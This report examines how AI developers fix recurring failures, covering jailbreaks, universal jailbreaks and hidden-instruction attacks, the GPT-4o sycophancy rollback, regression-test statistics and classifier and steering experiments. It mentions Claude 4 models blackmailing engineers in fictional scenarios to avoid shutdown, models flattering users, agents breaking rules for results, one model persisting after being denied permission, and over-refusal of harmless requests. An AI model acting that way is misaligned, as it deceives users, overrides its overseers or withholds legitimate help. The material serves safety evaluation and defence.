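# When a Known AI Failure Comes Back: What Counts as an Adequate Fix

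## What a fix is, and the ways a fixed failure returns

Remediation is everything a developer does about a known failure in an AI system: changing the system, testing the change, warning people, reporting to authorities and, where nothing else works, withdrawing the product. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can answer questions, write code or carry out tasks on a computer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell them as chatbots and coding tools, and rent them to other firms that build their own products. Their faults are harder to repair than those of ordinary software. An engineer can find the faulty line in a payroll program and correct it, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, and no single number contains the mistake. So a developer may announce a fix in good faith and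 then see the same failure again, which is called a recurrence.

### The layers of an AI product

Those numbers are the weights, the bottom layer of any product. Retraining changes them, either through further training on examples of the desired behaviour or by training the model again from scratch. A fix at any of the layers above leaves the weights unchanged and is called a patch. One such layer is the instructions that guide the model's behaviour, which developers usually put in a "system prompt" that the model reads before each conversation. Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Product rules determine what the model may do in a given setting, such as whether it needs approval before spending money. Account controls determine who may use the model and let the developer restrict or ban a person.

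OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models released that July, describes all of these in one product. OpenAI trained the models to refuse dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. It put the policy on when to ask for a user's confirmation into the system message, partly so it could change the policy quickly. A fast classifier sends conversations on these two subjects to a slower model, which checks the answer and can block it. Users who repeatedly seek harmful help may lose access, while vetted researchers can get more access than the public.

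Some layers change much faster than others. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot flatter its users, feed their anger and urge them to act impulsively. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed the system prompt late on the Sunday after the release, which reduced the problem, and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version of the model that took about 24 hours. Neither step repaired the new model, and to do that OpenAI had to look at the training. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the signal that limited flattery.

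Developers can also move a fix from one layer to another. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions to keep them from overwriting users' work. For GPT-5.6, it trained the models to be cautious and stopped relying on those instructions. The flagship model scored 0.83 on a test of avoiding such damage, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor, though the two tied on a stricter measure that also counted whether the model completed the task.

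The connections between layers can fail too. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in which 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A separate filter, WildGuard, was meant to stop harmful requests. While judging entries, the organisers discovered that when the filter flagged a request, their set-up only asked OLMo to refuse. They could have inserted a guaranteed refusal instead, and not doing so made the whole product easier to trick.

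### Bad outputs, jailbreaks and habits

Language models choose their words partly by chance, so a single bad answer may be an accident. A failure mode is a kind of unwanted behaviour that many different inputs can trigger. The DEF CON judges sorted 200 reports with this distinction in mind, and eventually settled on paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. They received so many single prompts that tricked the model past its safeguards that they stopped paying for them after one day. McGregor and colleagues also raise two real cases in which lawyers filed briefs citing precedents that a model had made up. Whether there is anything specific to fix in such cases depends on whether they were bad luck within a known error rate or the result of a deeper problem.

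A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. Minor jailbreaks work only on requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole range of dangerous behaviours.

A hazardous capability, meaning the dangerous knowledge or skill that a jailbreak exposes, can remain in a model after the jailbreak is fixed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the leading developers, acknowledges in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that current safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability intact. Another jailbreak can then expose the same capability. Developers can try to remove it by filtering the training data or making the model "unlearn" it. But filtering also removes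 knowledge that vaccine researchers and security teams need, and modest further training may bring unlearned skills back.

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, occurs in ordinary conversations without an attacker, so a classifier that looks for suspicious requests has nothing to detect. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested offered users more considerations for their view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024.

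### Four forms of recurrence

In an invented case, a chatbot tells a user who missed a blood-pressure tablet to take two the next day. The user complains, and the developer announces a fix.

A fixed failure may return on the same input. For example, if the fix was a line in the system prompt and an employee shortening the prompt three months later deletes it, the original question will get the original answer again. Developers guard against this with regression tests, which they run after every change to see whether a fixed failure has returned or a working function has broken. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes using them to keep jailbreaks from earlier testing periods covered in its GPT-6 Astra model.

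A failure can also return while the line stays in place, because a variant of the original request works. A second user might ask in Portuguese, or ask whether her mother can "catch up" on her tablets tonight. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains why. A model learns the boundary between refusing and answering only approximately from its training data, so some inputs will fall on the wrong side. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found universal jailbreaks in every round of its work on GPT-5.6. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks reported, but noted that the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

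Meanwhile a pharmacy chain has built an app on the same model. The app runs on the chain's own instructions, without the developer's added line, so its customers still get the advice to double up. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text, which makes this form of return easy to miss. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. A developer needs to know which of these the reporter used. Some flaws also affect rival developers' models, and the recipient of a report does not by default pass it on.

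The last way a fixed failure can return is through an upgrade. If the examples that taught the old model about missed tablets carry less weight in its successor's training mix, the new model can go back to recommending a double dose. Some patches do not carry over either. OpenAI's newest classifiers, for example, read a model's internal activity, so the company has to train them separately for each model.

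Newer models are not reliably safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine pairs of older and newer models on the same 40 scenarios, which test whether AI agents break rules in pursuit of a result. The rate of misconduct fell in five pairs and rose in four, with the largest increase, 22.8 percentage points, in Grok. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), average sycophancy scores for three generations of Google's Gemini went from 1.43 to 1.83 and back to 1.48, a small but statistically clear change. Both studies are evidence that safety can decline from one model to the next, but neither followed a failure that a developer had declared fixed, so they don't show how often a particular fix fails.

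### Six questions about any fix

Judging a fix requires asking how fast it came, how much of the failure it covers, how long it lasts, what it breaks, whom the developer told, and who checked it. A fix can do well on one of these and badly on another.

How quickly a company can fix a failure depends on which layer it changes. In the flattery case, the prompt change took hours and the rollback about a day, but the investigation into the training was still under way when OpenAI published its account. In its proposals on sycophancy, Georgetown Law (2025) suggested that companies keep a public response timeline, with 24 hours as the example for high-risk outputs. That seems realistic for a patch, but some jailbreaks have no quick patch. In its draft severity scale, Anthropic allows a higher rating when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to address.

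It is easy to overestimate how much a fix covers. The best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found against GPT-5.6 succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks at first, and on none after further work. The zero applies only to that attack at that time, since attackers adapt and the model's weights can change. According to the Frontier Model Forum, further training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo a model's safety training.

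A fix can also damage things that worked, most often by making a safeguard block harmless requests. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.4 responded safely to the most severe requests more often than GPT-5.2 (96.1% against 90.0%), but it also refused twice as many harmless ones (30.4% against 15.2%). GPT-5.5 then cut wrongful refusals to 8.3% with hardly any loss on the severe requests, though it did worse on the ambiguous ones in between. Later models can therefore reduce the tradeoff between safety and wrongful refusals. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports improvements in both, though two days earlier the company had warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

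Users may have acted on bad advice before the fix, which is one reason to ask whether the developer told them about the failure. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) announced a joint letter to AI companies in December, and MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* quotes its demand that companies "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" who had received harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs. Other developers may need to know too. Security researchers have long used coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes after an agreed time for fixing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, object that the confidentiality terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's main bounty programmes can silence the finder indefinitely, in Anthropic's case even about resolved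 flaws. A report to the developer can also serve legally as prior notice, proof that the developer knew of the failure before a later harm.

Often only the developer checks a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies grade the severity of reports themselves, often against unpublished criteria, and have a reputational reason to grade low. The two have a stake in this, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, but the conflict of interest they describe is clear without relying on their judgment.

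### Three standards of adequacy

In the missed tablet case, the developer blocks the reported question within a day, but two months later the Portuguese version gets through. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether the fix was adequate, because they hold the developer to different standards.

On the reported-case view, the failure was fixed, because the developer learned of one thing and stopped it. A company can meet this duty quickly, an outsider can check it by trying the input, and a narrow block should disturb fewer harmless requests than a broad one. A wider duty would require a guarantee that nobody can give, since Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Developers do report results for specific cases. After the Fable 5 dispute of June 2026, Anthropic stated that a new classifier blocked the specific reported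 technique in over 99% of cases.

On the whole-class view, the fix failed because the harm comes from the failure mode, and the new wording makes the second patient no better off. The first report gave the developer one example, and the developer is in the best position to find the rest because it has the model and the engineers. CNAS wants a standing US government process to reproduce reported jailbreaks and their variants and test them on models from across the industry. Whether developers can fix a whole class on demand is disputed. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let defenders block a whole class from a few examples. It is also unclear how broad a class is, for example whether it includes only bad advice about doubled tablets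 or bad medical advice of every kind.

How much a single gap matters depends on the harm. A wrong answer about tablets can do all its damage in one exchange. In cybersecurity, OpenAI says it worries mainly about universal jailbreaks, because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and finding a new jailbreak for each would soon become impractical.

Under the sound-process view, whether a fix was adequate depends on what the developer did. If it reproduced the failure, searched for variants, tested its other products and watched for a recurrence, then the Portuguese question was bad luck. If it did none of this, the fix was inadequate even if no second patient ever asked. Judging conduct is fairer than judging outcomes because nobody can foresee every input, but it is hard to specify what counts as sound. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that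 grades AI companies on safety, noted that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, a tier of safeguards in the company's safety policy, requires "rapid remediation" but sets no measurable protocol for it. The flattering version of GPT-4o had been through OpenAI's full review. Some expert testers thought its behaviour slightly off, but the scores looked good and no deployment test measured flattery.

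## What tests can and cannot prove about a fix

A developer that has blocked bad advice about missed tablets can test the block on thousands of questions, but patients can word the question in more ways than anyone could test, so some doubt remains about any fix. How much doubt remains depends on how many tests the developer ran, how it chose them, and whether it was testing for the right failure.

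### The argument that no safeguard is complete

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, extends this result to the safeguards around AI models. According to a 9 June 2026 announcement from NIST, the US government's standards agency, where Vassilev is a senior scientist, no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt that an attacker might devise.

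Vassilev assumes that a developer's policy divides all prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and that whatever enforces the policy works by computation. Vassilev calls the enforcer a "checker", which accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. At first, Vassilev also allows prompts of any length. There are then infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding irrelevant text.

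The proof uses the statement that no computer program of length n or less can print a particular unacceptable prompt, where n is a large number. Only finitely many programs are that short and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many prompts. If the checker could prove it for one of them, someone could write a program that searches through all possible proofs until it finds such a proof, then prints the prompt. This program needs only some fixed instructions and the digits of n, so for a large enough n it would be shorter than n. It would then print a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never prove the statement for any of these prompts, although it is true of them.

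Real models accept prompts only up to a certain length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for this finite case, and points out that the length limits are now so large that no organisation could try every possible prompt.

The announcement claims more than the proof shows. The proof shows that the checker cannot prove a certain fact about the length of programs, but a filter can block a prompt without settling that fact. For example, nothing in the proof rules out a filter that blocks every prompt, which would be useless but would let no harmful prompt through. The claim that some prompt always succeeds therefore depends on the paper's less formal argument about ambiguity. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a question about history, an academic question or a request for attack instructions. A useful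 model has to answer many requests like this, and it will sometimes guess wrong. This argument seems right, and it fits the experience of testers who keep finding new jailbreaks, but it relies on how language works rather than on a formal proof.

Even in its strongest form, the theorem would prove only that a gap exists. It would not show how many gaps there are, how hard they are to find or how much harm they do. A filter that stops a single wording and a filter that stops 999 variants in 1,000 are both imperfect, so a developer cannot use the theorem to excuse the first. Vassilev instead treats the theorem as a reason to keep improving defenses. The proof does not show attackers how to find a gap, and each rule that a developer adds for a newly discovered prompt may defeat attacks that used to work. NIST recommends a constant search for new attacks, continuous updates, and plans to limit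 the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make finding the next gap take more resources than attackers have.

That goal makes sense for attackers, who have budgets. A patient asking about a tablet spends nothing and runs into the failure by accident, so the developer has to estimate how often that happens.

### How much a clean result supports

Suppose the developer asks 300 different questions about missed tablets and gets no bad answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. A rate much above 1% would probably have produced at least one failure, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is under 1%. For n questions with no failures, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

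Even with a 1% failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they leave open (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | about 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 1% |

Even a low failure rate matters in a widely used product. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the flattery problem of April 2025, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in a thousand of them asked about a missed dose, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 500 bad answers every week.

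Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, and the bound also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask. A developer who asks one question 300 times learns only about that question. *PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for how models misuse what they remember about a user, found that GPT-5.2 gave a sycophantic answer in 36% of the test cases on the first try. The model had failed at least once in 49% of them after two tries and in 59% after three. If the tries had been independent, those figures would have been 59% and 74%. The observed figures are lower because some cases fail almost every time and others hardly ever, so a tester usually learns more from a new question than from another run of an old one.

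Attackers learn from each refusal, so their attempts are not independent, and later ones may be more likely to succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with simulated attackers that adjust their approach during a conversation. The model passed only if it withstood every attempt. An outside firm, Gray Swan, also tested Astra against instructions hidden in material the model reads while working, such as web pages. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts had been independent, the rates per attempt would be about 0.6% and 2.1%. A company that published only the single-attempt rates could make both models look nearly perfect.

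Developers usually have another AI model grade the answers, so a test with no recorded failures shows only that the grader detected none. If the grader misses one bad answer in four, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 4/n.

### Building a regression test

The developer first reproduces the failure and measures how often it happens, recording the exact question, the product, the model version and the settings, and asking the question many times. If the chatbot recommends a double dose in 40 of 200 runs, or 20%, ten good answers after the fix are weak evidence, because an unfixed model would give ten in a row about one time in nine.

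Next, the developer needs variants of the reported case. For the tablet case, these would include other wordings, other languages, other medicines, questions from a carer, and questions asked late in a long conversation. It helps if some of the writers have never seen the fix, because people who know what a filter detects tend to write questions that it catches. Real complaints are also a good source. OpenAI keeps a set of conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and for each new model it counts how often the model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. The count of repeated errors checks the reported case, and the count of all errors gives some idea of the wider class.

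The developer then sets aside part of the family, and nobody uses that part to train the model or tune the filter. Without this held-out set, a good score may only mean that the model has learned the test. In one set of jailbreak tests for Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that had contributed nothing to the training data. It built another test only after Astra's training was complete. This one checks whether the AI still tries to get its way after a second model has refused it permission for an action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs at its highest effort setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. Once engineers have studied and fixed the failures found with a held-out set, they need new questions.

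A fix must not change good answers, so the test also needs questions that resemble the failure but deserve a normal answer. For example, the standard advice for some contraceptive pills is to take a missed pill even if that means taking two in one day. A filter that blocks every mention of taking two tablets would withhold correct advice from patients on those pills. The developer counts such false positives before and after the fix, with the same attention to sample size.

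The developer should set the threshold for release before anyone sees the results. A strict threshold can reject models that are good enough. If the rule is no failures in 3,000 held-out questions, a model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% maximum the test is meant to guarantee, would pass only 22% of the time. The developer will then be under pressure to try again, which weakens the guarantee. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a 300-question test by luck, so a developer that tests 20 such models and releases whichever one passes will more likely than not release a bad model. Testing the final candidate on fresh questions would prevent this.

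Finally, the test has to be run again on every new model and every product built on it, because scores sometimes fall. The blogger thezvi noted in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.4 had resisted 99.8% of the attacks in one of OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions, while its successor resisted 96.3%, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. A developer's customers have reason to repeat their tests even when the model's name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional users, compared August and October 2025 tests of GPT-5 that used the same 14 prompts and the same kind of access. It found that the balance of good and bad behaviour had reversed, while GPT-4o's results were roughly unchanged.

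### Telling a worse model from a faulty test

The best-known warning about changing models also shows how tests can mislead. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The March version correctly identified whether a number was prime 97.6% of the time, and the June version did so 2.4% of the time. The share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

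The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test measured a change in the model's usual answer and hardly any arithmetic. The June version also put formatting marks around its code, and Chen and his colleagues had counted that code as broken even when the program itself was fine. When they later added numbers that were not prime, the drop in accuracy was smaller, from 84% to 51%. I think the criticism refutes the popular reading of the study but not its main point, that a model sold under one name had changed enough in three months to break software that relied on its earlier behavior.

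Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, found a fault of this kind in their own work. They test world models, AI systems that predict how a scene will unfold, on 506 items. For each one, the model must pick which of two videos is physically possible. While checking their code, they noticed that the scoring program for V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, had been including empty entries in its averages. They corrected the scoring without changing the model. Accuracy rose only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but 5 items got worse and 6 got better. Most of those 11 went from right under every setting to wrong under every setting, or the reverse.

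A deliberate change to the scoring had larger effects. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points even though 114 items got worse, 100 got better, and the number of correct items fell from 228 to 226. The percentage rose because more items ended in a tie, and the calculation excluded ties. Both examples come from one system that Huo and colleagues examined after the fact, so they don't show how common such faults are, but they are a good reason why a developer should compare results item by item and record the scoring program's version along with the model's.

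Averages can also hide a real decline. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 fell sharply on a measure called advice restraint, by 2.44 points over 30 scenarios, though its overall score did not reflect the drop. An earlier draft also reported a decline on this measure between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, but that comparison used only four shared scenarios. On properly matched scenarios, the newer version did better. *The Granularity Gap* likewise traces the rise in flattery in Google's Gemini 2.5 mainly to particular categories and model variants.

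Sometimes the problem is in the test items. GPT-5.5 scored significantly lower than its predecessor on hateful content, and OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Such explanations can be correct, but a developer has more reason to look for them when a score falls than when it rises.

### The missing test for flattery

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed every formal check because none measured flattery. At the time, OpenAI put new models through automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, hands-on sessions with expert staff, safety tests, and a trial with a small share of users. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for invented facts and deception mainly to track progress.

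The user trial could not have caught the problem. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model, and the trial's assessment was based partly on the same kind of ratings. If people like flattery, training a model on their approval makes it flatter them more, and that change looks like an improvement on a test of their approval.

In the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had made many candidate versions and used test scores to narrow them to a handful. Users in the trial preferred one of these, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager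 to praise people and keep them talking.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI had reason to measure sycophancy, because its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

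OpenAI's rollback returned users to a late-March version known as GG, one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further. A regression test that only checks whether a model is worse than the last one would have accepted GG as the standard. To judge a fix, a developer also needs an absolute limit on how much of the behaviour is acceptable.

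OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for stopping a launch. It committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when user trials looked good. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

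### Whether later releases kept the promise

The first major release after the promise included the missing test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. Early measurements on real traffic showed sycophancy falling by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training signal and did not state whether the published test used a different grader, so some of the gain might reflect the model learning to score well with that grader. Outside evidence supports a smaller improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found ChatGPT-5 less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in the chat interface, but ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

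The published scores stop after that. Four later OpenAI reports have no section on sycophancy: *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on that August's ChatGPT update. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but outsiders cannot track the one number that would show whether this failure is coming back.

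It is harder to judge whether bad results now stop a launch, because a launch that OpenAI stopped might never become public. The launches that went ahead give some indication. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the previous version on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, in both fixed tests and early user data, though the user data were too limited to be conclusive. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse on self-harm. In the August 2026 update, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of acceptable messages in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 0.967 to 0.901. The drop was statistically significant, and the share of unacceptable messages tripled. OpenAI released all three models and said it would keep monitoring or investigating.

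For GPT-5.3 and the August update, OpenAI pointed out that its online trials had shown no increase in bad responses about self-harm. These trials are better evidence than the ones in April 2025 because they measured the harmful behaviour itself rather than users' approval. The fixed tests also use deliberately hard conversations and leave out ChatGPT's safeguards around the model. But OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.1 report that such trials have wide error bars, because the behaviour is rare and the trials are small. Under the 3/n bound, a trial with few relevant conversations can easily miss a rare failure that has become three times as common. OpenAI had promised to let a worrying proxy outweigh a reassuring user trial, but here it did the reverse. When it explained the August decision, it did not name a score that would have stopped the launch.

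Other parts of the record are better. In the GPT-5.5 Instant report, OpenAI began marking statistically significant declines from the previous model, which makes them harder to overlook. OpenAI also required GPT-6 Astra to pass new alignment tests before staff could use it, and reports that the model improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. The company has also announced at least some small changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) covers one from February, which Altman described as "not a huge change".

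GPT-4o stayed available long after its successor had scored better. OpenAI intended to retire it when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but withdrew it only on 13 February 2026. By then it was the subject of several lawsuits, and according to Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, it still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model. For those six months, people who kept using GPT-4o did not benefit from the fix in the newer model.

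## Experiments that compare filters, retraining and removal

When the bad advice about missed tablets comes back in Portuguese, the developer can block it with a filter, train the model to answer differently, or rebuild the model from different data. Researchers have tested all three, but on different models and failures, so the scores are not directly comparable. The experiments do show where each approach tends to fail.

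### Blocking a class from a few examples

Experiments support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's answer to Google that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that attackers would eventually get past any defence, and studied how well a developer could recover after seeing an attack. They tested six known jailbreak strategies on GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind a filter that read incoming requests. In the hardest version, they gave the defence only one successful attack per strategy. Another language model then wrote about 1,000 similar attacks for each strategy, and the researchers trained the filter on these and on ordinary harmless requests.

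The retrained filter cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%. Against altered versions of the strategies, which it had not been trained on, it cut the rate by 93.6%. A simpler defence that searched for telltale text patterns also worked well against the familiar attacks, but it lost much more of its effectiveness against the altered ones than the filter did.

A filter trained only on the reported examples let through 12% of attacks, averaged over familiar and altered ones, compared with about 1.3% for a filter trained on the generated attacks as well. A developer that trains a filter only on a reported case therefore gives up most of the protection that the report could provide.

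These results are two years old, and the test favoured the defence because the altered attacks were set in advance, so no attacker could study the new filter and look for a way around it. The method also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the filter was trained on requests from the same collection used for this test, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge may have helped. They also warn against relying on rapid response where a single answer can do serious harm, because the fix comes only after an attack has succeeded.

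Anthropic has tested its filters against people who adapt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a system that generates its training examples from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, so the company can update the list and generate new examples when threats change. One classifier checked requests and another checked answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could exploit this separation because the classifier checking answers did not receive the requests. They replaced the pair with a classifier that checks each answer together with its request, then reduced the computation needed by having a small classifier screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first check is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity.

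Paid testers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues recorded a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Real requests refused |
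|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In about 1,736 hours of testing the final system, nobody found an attack that got all eight answers at that level of detail. But one vulnerability is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the oldest system's true rate was 18.7 per million attempts, it would have had about a 12% chance of showing at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps.

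The choice of testers also mattered. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got all eight answers from the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

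Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system. But when they rebuilt the older design for their own comparison, it refused only 0.073%, so the new design probably accounts for little of the improvement. A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals will have been correct. The check on internal activity flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so biologists probably meet wrongful refusals much more often than the average user does.

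### Damage close to the repair

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) test for this kind of damage, starting from mistakes each model actually made. They put 15,314 harmful prompts to eight open models, then used an automatic filter, a ranking and manual checks to select 50 serious failures for each model, 400 in all.

For each failure, another language model wrote 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and 10 harmless neighbours. Half of the neighbours kept the structure of the original request and half reused its key words. In the tablet case, asking what to do after missing a bus would keep the structure, and asking how tablets are made would reuse a key word. A good repair makes the model refuse the harmful variants and still answer the neighbours.

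Canesse and colleagues tested four forms of activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers find a pattern of activity associated with refusing, then strengthen it. The simplest form, AST, does this for every request. The other three, CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer, try in different ways to leave harmless requests unaffected.

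On Gemma 4B, a small Google model, AST raised the refusal rate for the harmful requests from 18.2% to 87.1%. But the model then answered only 28.4% of the harmless neighbours, down from 98.8%. A developer that tested only harmful variants would have considered this an excellent fix. AdaSteer did equally well on the harmful requests, and the model still answered 86.7% of the neighbours, so much of the damage was avoidable. With AdaSteer, however, Meta's Llama 8B answered only 65.3% of the neighbours, so a developer can't assume that a method will be as precise on one model as it was on another.

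General tests can miss this damage, and tests on neighbours can miss a drop in general performance, so a developer needs both. With CAST, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by only 0.07 points, while the share of neighbours it answered fell by 26.3 points. With AlphaSteer, Mistral 7B still answered 95.8% of the neighbours, but its MMLU score fell by more than 10 points.

The unpatched models already refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful requests in these families, so a few refusals after a fix are weak evidence that the fix worked.

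The variants in PatchBench are mild, and none comes from an attacker responding to the patch. The automatic grader agreed with human reviewers 92.6% of the time and missed refusals more often than it flagged refusals that weren't there, so harmless requests were probably refused slightly more often than reported. Canesse and colleagues also leave open how side effects accumulate when a developer repairs many failures at once.

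### Whether retraining reaches new cases

Retraining could in principle do better than a patch, because a model that has learned why an answer is wrong should avoid the same mistake in situations that nobody listed. Anthropic could test this on its Claude 4 models, which had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the blackmail mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered models acting on their own with software tools.

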